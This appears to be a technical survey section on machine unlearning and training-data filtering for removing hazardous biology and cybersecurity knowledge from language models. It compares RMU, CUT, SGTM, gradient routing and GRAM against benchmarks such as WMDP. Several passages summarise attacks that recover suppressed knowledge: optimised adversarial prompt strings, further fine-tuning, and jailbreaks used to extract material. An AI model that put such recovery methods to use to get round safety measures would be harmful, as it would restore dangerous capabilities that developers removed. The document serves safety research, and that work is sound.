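The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* tests a method called CUT, which works much like RMU. CUT pushes the model's activations in the direction that distinguishes a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert. The table gives two models' percentage accuracy before and after CUT. MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects, including those in the last three rows. Guessing would score 25%.

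| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | After | Yi-34B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry (no texts given) | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

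The developers had also set aside 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This suggests that the models also forgot dangerous knowledge that the benchmark doesn't contain, though the private questions may come from the same papers.

Other methods did worse with the same texts. SSD, which had removed Goel and colleagues' backdoor using a partial list, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 55.2% while reducing its MMLU score to 41.5%.

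### Leaving out words

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang and colleagues kept every text in WMDP's biology forget set but masked random tokens in each. On Zephyr-7B, RMU and NPO worked about as well with up to roughly 30% of the tokens masked as with intact texts, but clearly less well beyond that. RMU lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 63.9% to 32.3% with intact texts and to 33.8% with 30% masking.

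Unlearning also worked with paraphrases. When Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite every text before unlearning, accuracy fell to 31.4%. They also tried rewritten texts with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a program recognise machine-written text. Light watermarks made little difference, but one method's strongest setting, which made the prose clumsy and repetitive, left accuracy at 37.6%. On MUSE's Harry Potter task, NPO almost eliminated verbatim reproduction with every altered version of the novels. However, the score for knowledge the model should keep fell from 66.9 to 50.7 with the rewritten text, but only to 57.2 with the intact text.

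Repetition probably explains much of this tolerance. If an important word occurs three times in a text and each occurrence has a 30% chance of being masked, at least one survives with probability $1 - 0.3^3$, or 97.3%. With 90% masking, that probability drops to 27.1%. Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity, and RMU worked about as well when trained on those words alone.

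They also compared which questions the unlearned models got wrong. More than 93% of the errors matched those of the model that had unlearned from intact texts. Two models that each miss about two-thirds of the questions at random would share only about two-thirds of their errors, so the overlap is more than coincidence. But it may not prove that the models lost the same facts. For example, two damaged models that both tend to choose answer B would also share many errors.

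### Leaving out documents

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, left whole documents out of WMDP's forget sets. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can replace the whole. They drew random subsets of the documents, repeated each draw five times, and used the subsets for unlearning on Zephyr-7B. The table gives the model's average accuracy on the hazardous questions, in per cent.

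| Forget set | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Computer security, RMU | Computer security, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| Full set | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 |
| Random 10% | 27.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| Random 5% | 28.0 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 32.8 |

MMLU accuracy with the 5% samples stayed within two percentage points of accuracy with the full set. Three methods of choosing documents that were more elaborate than random selection did little better.

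The full set is itself a small sample. Pal and colleagues point out that the usual RMU set-up uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 articles. If their full set consists of the same 600 articles, a 5% sample of it is about 30 articles.

Smaller samples needed more passes through the data. RMU normally makes one pass, but a 1% sample needed more than 70 to match the full set. Seventy passes through 1% of the texts involve about as much training as 0.7 of a pass through all of them, so the model gets a similar amount of training from much less varied text.

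Pal and colleagues found the same effect on MUSE, where a model trained to forget a few passages from the Harry Potter novels or news articles also stopped reciting other passages. The same kind of spread was a problem for the song requests that Jha and colleagues tested, but it helps a developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge.

Pal and colleagues suspect that unlearning looks easy on the benchmarks because the benchmark documents have so much in common, and that the effect might shrink considerably if the documents were independent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on partial requests, forgetting hardly spread between TOFU's largely unrelated facts, which supports this suspicion.

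### Writing the sample from scratch

A developer may have no expert collection to draw from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had the language model GPT-4o-mini write forget sets in the style of a textbook, given only the name of the field. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model divides the field into 10 subfields.
2. It writes 20 points about each subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to doctoral students, which makes 800 points.
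3. It writes five short chapters on each point, or 4,000 in all.

Zhu and colleagues then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest. They compared this set with WMDP's expert collections and two cheaper alternatives: web text that GPT-4o-mini judged relevant to the field, and lists of key facts that it wrote without the intermediate steps. For Harry Potter, they used excerpts from the novels as the comparison set.

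They tested two models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, representation rerouting (RR) and erasure of language memory (ELM). Their score rewards forgetting and penalises damage equally:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2} S_f + \tfrac{1}{2} S_r.$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on questions about the field, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. The table gives the average of $U$ over the six combinations of model and method.

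| Field | Expert texts or excerpts | Textbook | Filtered web text | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.5 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| Computer security | 15.0 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | – | – |

The rows aren't comparable, because a model that started with higher accuracy can lose more. If Mistral were reduced to guessing without any other damage, it would score about 31 on biosecurity but only 20 on computer security.

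In biosecurity, the expert texts scored higher than the textbook in five of the six combinations, so Zhu and colleagues' description of the textbook sets as comparable to the expert ones is too generous here. RMU lowered Llama3's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert texts, but only to 49.2% with the textbook. GPT-4o-mini may have missed important topics or avoided sensitive detail. The expert set also had an advantage because it included papers the questions were based on, so the textbook results may be a fairer measure of how well forgetting spreads from an independent sample.

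The textbook did better than the novels in all six Harry Potter combinations. It probably helps that a textbook states facts about the characters directly, while much of a novel is ordinary dialogue and description. But the test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether the model could still recite the novels.

Variety mattered in two of the three fields. When Zhu and colleagues removed the steps that produce subfields, points and audiences, the text became more repetitive, and the average score fell from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter. The score for computer security hardly changed. A sample can also be on topic and still badly damage a model's other abilities. When Zhu and colleagues used a computer-security set that others had scraped from the web, RMU lowered Mistral's hazardous-knowledge score to 27.0%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy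 on a mathematics test from 50.2% to 4.5%.

Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger outside model may write about things the target model doesn't know and miss things it does know. In their method, BiForget, the target model writes its own forget set. It names concepts or characters from the field, then writes questions, answers and passages about them. Xu and colleagues then use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, to draw out material that ordinary prompts miss. They also keep question-and-answer pairs to which the model gives unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. For Harry Potter, this produced a more varied set than earlier ones, with half as much text. When Zhu and colleagues tried RR with textbooks written by the target model, Mistral's worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama3's did worse on biosecurity.

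### Why thirty articles can do the work of hundreds

RMU has the same target for every forget text, so the model can learn to reach it by responding to whatever the texts have in common, such as specialist vocabulary. In a simplified picture, the activations for a text $x$ are

$$h(x) = s(x)\,\mathbf{v} + r(x),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction shared by texts from the field, $s(x)$ is how strongly the text shows it, and $r(x)$ is everything else. Suppose unlearning teaches the model to add a disruptive vector $\mathbf{w}$ in proportion to $s(x)$:

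$$h'(x) = h(x) + s(x)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

Thirty articles may be enough to learn $\mathbf{w}$, because each contains $\mathbf{v}$. The change then affects any text with a large $s(x)$, including articles that nobody collected. Pal and colleagues found that keywords alone produced most of the forgetting their samples did. This fits the explanation, though they didn't look for such a direction inside the model.

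A sample is of much less use to a developer who retrains. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, studied how many unwanted examples a developer must delete before training again. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of the unwanted data, $p_2$ that of the data to keep, and $p$ that of the data after deletion. They require

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\|\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

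The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as $p$ becomes worse at predicting data drawn from $q$. The distribution of the edited data must therefore predict data from the unwanted field poorly and all other data well.

The researchers compared random deletion with selective deletion, which starts with the unwanted examples that least resemble the data to keep. The table shows what percentage of the unwanted examples they had to delete to halve the retrained model's score on the unwanted kind of data.

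| Unwanted data | Random | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 100 | 85 |
| Spam messages | 90 | 75 |
| Pictures of cats | 80 | 50 |

The most distinctive examples matter most because they pull the model furthest towards the unwanted data. Allouah and colleagues show that, for two similar bell curves and ignoring constants, reaching a removal level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 requires deleting a share $1-\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ of the unwanted examples if they are chosen at random, but only $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/4}$ if the most distinctive are deleted first. With $\alpha = 0.75$, these shares are 50% and 29%.

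Even the selective figures are far above 5%. These are small classification tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to language models, but the reason for the difference probably does. As with poisoned data, a model retrained after a partial deletion relearns the subject from the remaining articles, whereas RMU and NPO don't train on them. Unlearning a small sample can therefore suppress knowledge of a field, but it can't reproduce the effect of never training on it.

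### The harmless knowledge nearby

Unlearning that spreads through a field will also affect its harmless parts. After CUT, Zephyr scored slightly below chance on ordinary virology questions. Yi-34B lost 38 percentage points on the general computer-security questions in MMLU, more than twice the 17 points it lost on the hazardous ones. Scores on college biology fell much less. The average over all MMLU subjects fell by only 1.5 points for Zephyr and 3.9 for Yi, because most of the 57 subjects are unrelated to either field.

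WMDP's developers saw the same pattern with harmless subjects. They made Zephyr forget law by training it on textbook passages, and its accuracy in law fell from 56.7% to 22.9%. Its accuracy in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. When they made it forget physics instead, its accuracy in college and high-school mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%.

A retain set of general biology or computing texts might protect these neighbouring subjects. The developers built such sets but used Wikipedia articles instead, because CUT worked better when the retain texts differed clearly from the forget texts, and similar texts could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. The developers suggest that companies could give approved researchers access to the original model, so that people who study viruses or defend computer systems don't lose a useful tool.

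The theory by Allouah and colleagues gives a way to think about this cost, although it concerns training data and not a model's activations. For two bell curves of equal width, the smallest possible damage at removal level $\alpha$ is

$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)}\right)^2 \quad\text{for } \alpha \ge \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2),$$

and zero for smaller $\alpha$. Suppose a developer wants $\alpha = 0.5$. If the unwanted and useful data are far apart, with a divergence of 2, this costs nothing. If they are close together, with a divergence of 0.02, then $\varepsilon = (0.707 - 0.141)^2 = 0.32$. Poetry is a long way from virology, so a model can forget one without the other, but hazardous virology and ordinary virology overlap.

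### What an average leaves out

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest evenly among four options, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The first version of WMDP had 1,520 biology questions. By this formula, Zephyr could answer about 820 of them without guessing before CUT and 87 afterwards. The average doesn't show whether those 87 are scattered trivia or cover most of what somebody needs to know about one topic.

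Good questions about a field also can't show that a model has lost the knowledge completely. Pal and colleagues attacked models that had unlearned biology with RMU by adding optimised strings of text to the prompts. Accuracy had been 64.7% before unlearning. The attack raised it from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model that used the full forget set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for models that used 5% of it. WMDP's developers had found CUT resistant to a similar attack, but they tried only one prompt in each field. Unlearning with the small sample therefore made the knowledge about as hard to reach as unlearning with the full set did, but neither removed it.

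When Pal and colleagues trained models a little longer after unlearning, on 600 unrelated mathematics problems or news items, some hazardous knowledge returned. In some cases, including biology knowledge after training on mathematics problems, it returned faster and further in models that had unlearned from a small sample.

### Words, documents and topics

A forget set can be missing words, documents or whole topics. Wang and colleagues tested missing words, since every document stayed in their forget set in some form. Pal and colleagues tested missing documents. Neither group tested missing topics, which are the most likely mistake for a curator who doesn't know the field well.

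A random sample usually includes every large topic. Thirty random articles have a 96% chance of including a topic that makes up a tenth of the forget set. They have a 74% chance of missing one that makes up a hundredth, but the omission would hardly change the benchmark score. If that topic also supplies a hundredth of the questions, a model that answers them all correctly instead of guessing scores only 0.75 percentage points higher. The results for RMU with 5% samples of the biology set varied more than that between draws, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

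The chemistry scores give some idea of what happens when the sample omits a larger topic. WMDP's developers gave CUT no chemistry texts, and both models kept nearly all their hazardous chemistry knowledge while losing most of their hazardous biology knowledge. But chemistry is a separate field, and the damage to virology and jurisprudence suggests that the models would lose more of their knowledge of an omitted topic closer to the sample.

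Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing omitted topics within a field, because GPT-4o-mini chose the subfields. They didn't check which WMDP topics it had missed, so it's unclear whether those omissions explain the weaker biosecurity results. BiForget's stopping rule, which is meant to ensure broad coverage, ends generation when new samples no longer add much variety to the set. This can show that the model has begun to repeat itself, but topics it never wrote about don't affect the measurement. Kim and colleagues' model, for example, produced well under half of its knowledge without specific prompting.

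WMDP's biology questions fall into six categories, so researchers could leave every text on one category out of the unlearning data and report the score for that category separately. They would need to repeat this for all six, because the model might forget a category that shares most of its vocabulary with the others but retain almost all of a more isolated one.

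## Marking hazardous documents before training and missing some

Unlearning from a sample can suppress a model's knowledge of a hazardous field, but attackers can recover much of it. A developer can instead label the hazardous documents before training and leave them out. The labeled documents still form a forget set, and a person or program has to check every document in the corpus to list them.

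### What small error rates add up to

Suppose a corpus contains a billion documents and 0.1% of them, or one million, are hazardous. The developer's classifier catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It finds 950,000 hazardous documents and misses 50,000. It also flags about 10 million of the 999 million harmless documents, so its precision is

$$\frac{950{,}000}{950{,}000 + 9{,}990{,}000} \approx 8.7\%.$$

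More than nine in ten of the documents the developer throws away are harmless, because hazardous text is rare. If a tenth of the corpus were hazardous, 91% of the documents flagged by the same classifier would be hazardous.

The developer could lower the threshold for flagging a document, which would reduce the 50,000 misses but add to the 10 million false alarms. Many of the false alarms would probably be ordinary biology or chemistry texts, since these look most like the hazardous ones.

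Running a good classifier on a billion documents takes a lot of computation, so a developer may use a fast keyword search first and send only the matches to the classifier. The combined recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If the search finds 97% of the hazardous documents and the classifier recognises 98% of those, the combined recall is 95%. A better classifier can't recover the documents the search missed, because it never receives them.

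### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2026) built a two-stage filter of this kind. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, which researchers also use for unlearning. A program kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then review the rest and restore the harmless ones, such as advice to cover your mouth when you cough. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training.

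O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, using 500 billion tokens in the main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with more high-quality and specialist text. The strong filter removed every document the keyword search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final one. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. They deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

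The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to complete a statement instead of choosing from a list. On multiple-choice questions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations much as RMU does, lowered the multiple-choice scores further. The filters caused no apparent loss of knowledge outside biology.

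Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. They trained the models further on WMDP's biology texts, and the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens). That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by earlier post-training methods had withstood. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run many more, so the main obstacle may be finding good data.

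Filtering the training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences worked once the researchers both provided the abstracts and trained the models further.

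These results don't show how much hazardous biology the filter missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports 98% recall and 44% precision for the classifier, so it flags about 125 harmless documents for every 98 hazardous ones it catches. But those figures exclude any hazardous documents the keyword search missed. The search terms also came from the collection that includes papers behind WMDP's questions. If a hazardous topic appears in neither the terms nor the questions, the filter could miss it and the test wouldn't detect the failure.

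### Reserving part of the model

A model learns from the hazardous documents a filter misses as it would from any others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) proposes a method that might limit the harm. The developer trains the model on all the documents but lets those labelled hazardous change only a reserved part of the weights, then deletes that part after training.

The simplest version to describe is the one that Shilov and colleagues developed, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Let $\theta_r$ be the reserved weights, $\theta_o$ all the others, and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss for the reserved weights. For a document with a hazardous label, one training step of size $\eta$ gives

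$$\theta_r' = \theta_r - \eta\, g_r, \qquad \theta_o' = \theta_o.$$

When a document is marked hazardous, the whole model predicts the next token, but training updates only the reserved weights. For documents that the developer is confident are harmless, the training program sets the reserved weights to zero, so that the other weights learn to predict the next token without them. All remaining documents, including any unlabeled hazardous ones, train the whole model in the ordinary way.

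Cloud and colleagues' original version blocks the gradients earlier, as they travel back through the network. According to Shilov and colleagues, this also disturbs the updates to the reserved weights and lets more information from labelled documents reach the other weights.

An unlabelled hazardous document can change any weight, so it isn't obvious why deleting the reserved part should remove what the model learned from it. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which they call absorption, has three steps:

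1. The labelled documents teach the reserved weights features that are useful for the whole subject.
2. When the model reads an unlabelled document on that subject, those features help it to predict the text.
3. The model then makes smaller errors on the document, so the other weights have less to learn from it.

The last step follows from the loss. As with gradient ascent, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the reserved weights raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient falls to a ninth of its size. The other weights still learn something from the document, but much less than they would have without the reserved weights.

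In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights on web text. When the next word was "California", and for no other word, they let the model learn only through one of the numbers that pass between its layers. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", so labeling one word had gathered related words in the same place.

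### Leaving labels out on purpose

Cloud and colleagues then trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. They labelled only some of these stories and treated the rest of them as ordinary training data. Whenever any labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted this retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting stories on other subjects, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

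They also tried DEMix, an older method that sends labelled documents through weights that no other document uses. It failed unless every forest story had a label. This supports the absorption explanation, because weights that never process an unlabelled story can't help predict it.

A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, labelled only 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza". Deleting the reserved neurons at first raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology texts (by 1.69). Cloud and colleagues repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by training it on two of the biology texts. Its loss ended 0.182 above the starting value on biology, compared with 0.032 on web text. This means the model gave the right token in a biology text about 17% less probability on average than before. The result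 was almost the same when they left out the 20 labelled tokens, so forgetting had spread beyond the labels, but a 17% reduction is far from removing the model's knowledge of virology.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of missing labels more precisely. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer, they reserved for Spanish one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 2,048 neurons. They withheld the labels from a random share of the Spanish stories. Filtering became much less effective when it missed even a few stories, while SGTM's performance declined slowly. With 1% of the labels missing, SGTM removed almost as much Spanish as a perfect filter. Its English was about as good as the filtered model's was 80% of the way through training.

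They calculate how much Spanish the remaining weights learned by comparing the model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{Spanish tokens without a label}}.$$

When a fifth of the labels were missing, the model trained with SGTM saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up knowing only as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage, which is the ratio of the second number to the first, was therefore about 0.007. For a filter it is always 1, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. The dataset contained 718 million Spanish tokens, so a filter would have had to remove 99.87% of them to match SGTM's result with 80% labelled.

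Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the labels missing. At every share of missing labels, it was higher in smaller models, down to the smallest tested, which had 8 million weights.

To see where unlabelled text has its effect, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels and calculated the gradients for new stories with all masking switched off. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish stories than from English ones, and Spanish stories updated the reserved weights more strongly than the other weights. This is direct evidence of absorption, but the other weights also received updates from both languages, which were similar in strength and only slightly stronger from English. Since the model learned little lasting Spanish outside the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the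 updates matters as well as their size.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Biology is harder to separate from other topics than Spanish is from English, because most stories are entirely in one language, while an article on medicine or farming may contain a good deal of biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. They withheld no labels this time, so the only labeling errors were the classifier's own.

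SGTM was compared with two filters. The weak one removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high penalty is good for biology, which the model is meant to forget, and bad for everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
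|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology while keeping more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The weak filter removed almost as much biology and did much less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the models throughout training. SGTM did better in that comparison, because it always had a higher biology loss than a model that was equally good at other subjects. They found a similar result when they removed articles on military history and warfare instead.

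Training with masks causes SGTM's 5% penalty on general knowledge (the paper also gives it as 6%). The filters have negative penalties because their models used the saved computation to train on more general text. If the developer could have used a filter, the loss from choosing SGTM is therefore larger than its penalty alone.

Shilov and colleagues also tested how long the models took to relearn biology. A model treated with RMU caught up with the unfiltered model after 13 million tokens of biology. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. The SGTM model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly worse overall, so they repeated the test against filtered models that they had stopped training early. The SGTM model then took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but its biology improved faster at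 first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Nobody knows how many biology passages the topic classifier missed, so we can't tell from this test how many missing labels SGTM tolerates. The test also measures only how well the models predict text, because at 254 million weights they were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP.

### Modules that a developer can switch off

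Biologists and security researchers have good reasons to want the knowledge that these methods delete. In principle, a developer could keep two versions of an SGTM model, one from before the deletion and one from after. But with the settings used on Wikipedia, the version from before the deletion had learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion, to 88%.

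*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this purpose called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each hazardous field. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General documents occasionally run with a random module switched on, so that the model works well whether a module is on or off. The developer can then turn each module on for approved users and off for everyone else, so a single training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations.

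In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp code. Every document had a correct label. With modules switched off, the model's knowledge closely matched that of separate models trained on filtered data. This was still true after the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens from each missing field. The filtered models took five training runs, compared with one for GRAM.

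Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered model of the same size in the missing fields. In a blog post about the work, they add that larger models were still better at those fields than smaller ones. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes.

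Roland and colleagues tested missing labels only on models with 400 million weights, removing the labels from half of all documents. Each unlabelled document then trained the general weights and every module. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 in the four fields, compared with 0.85 for a filter that had to keep the unlabelled documents. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the filter 0.99.

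General text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialist text, so the ratio can be as high as 0.60 even for fields the model is supposed to have lost. In an experiment with children's stories, filtering out every story on a topic still left an average ratio of 0.78. GRAM performed well in the half-labelled test only with a different design that used much smaller modules.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

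### How many labels can be missing

In these experiments, the method still removed more than a filter when up to half of the labels were missing. This favors a classifier that wrongly flags fewer harmless documents, even if it misses more hazardous ones. In the earlier example of a billion documents, a more cautious classifier might catch only 60% of the hazardous ones but flag just 0.05% of the harmless ones. It would miss 400,000 hazardous documents and wrongly label about 500,000 harmless ones instead of 10 million. If leakage were 0.02, as in the worst result for the bilingual model with up to 40% of labels missing, those 400,000 documents would teach the model as much as 8,000 would in ordinary training, whereas the filter that caught 95% left 50,000.

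The developer could therefore end up with a safer model and keep more useful text, even with a much less complete list. But the model might still learn something dangerous from just a few of the remaining 8,000 documents.

The calculation also assumes that the leakage measured for Spanish stories would apply to hazardous documents, which there is good reason to doubt. Shilov and colleagues withheld labels at random, as did Cloud and colleagues in the forest experiment, so every missed story resembled many labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as scanned reports, forum posts full of slang, or papers on a technique missing from its training examples. Its recall is 95% whether it misses one document in twenty on every topic or all the documents on a single topic that makes up a twentieth of the total. In the second case, the reserved weights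 may have learned little that helps to predict the missed documents, in which case the rest of the model would learn from them almost normally.

The tests with "California" and the 20 virology tokens are somewhat reassuring because forgetting spread to words that had no labels. The Wikipedia test is also somewhat reassuring, because the topic classifier's errors were presumably not random. But none of these experiments left out a whole topic and measured what the model still knew about it. In their blog post, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among the questions they want researchers to study.

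It's also unclear whether the tolerance for missing labels lasts in larger models. GRAM's tests with complete labels went up to 5 billion weights, but the half-labelled test stopped at 400 million. The fall in leakage between 8 and 64 million weights is encouraging, but today's leading models are far larger. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which could make a small leak more serious. Roland and colleagues don't know how the later training that turns a language model into an assistant would affect the separation.

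Labeling every hazardous document would still leave some problems unsolved. Cloud and colleagues note that a model might learn enough from general biology alone to help build a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in their prompts, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of a model trained with SGTM.

### Requests that arrive after training

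All of these methods need the labels before training starts. If Emma Clark asks a developer to make a finished model forget her, the developer has no reserved part to delete, because what the model learned about her is in its general weights. The same is true of the songwriter's lyrics and of any field that experts recognise as dangerous only after the model is in use.

A developer can't solve this by preparing a module for everyone who might ask. Roland and colleagues tried at most 20 modules, on children's stories, and the topics they switched off were already somewhat less well isolated than with four. One module for all private individuals would be more practical, but the developer couldn't remove Emma Clark's details from it without removing everybody else's. REM adds neurons to a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to plan ahead, but they still need a partial list and have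 to train the model again on the full dataset.

The developer could label the pages about Emma Clark and train a new model with part of it reserved for them. This would take at least as much computation as retraining without those pages. Its only advantage over retraining would be some protection against pages the search had missed, if they resembled the ones it had found.
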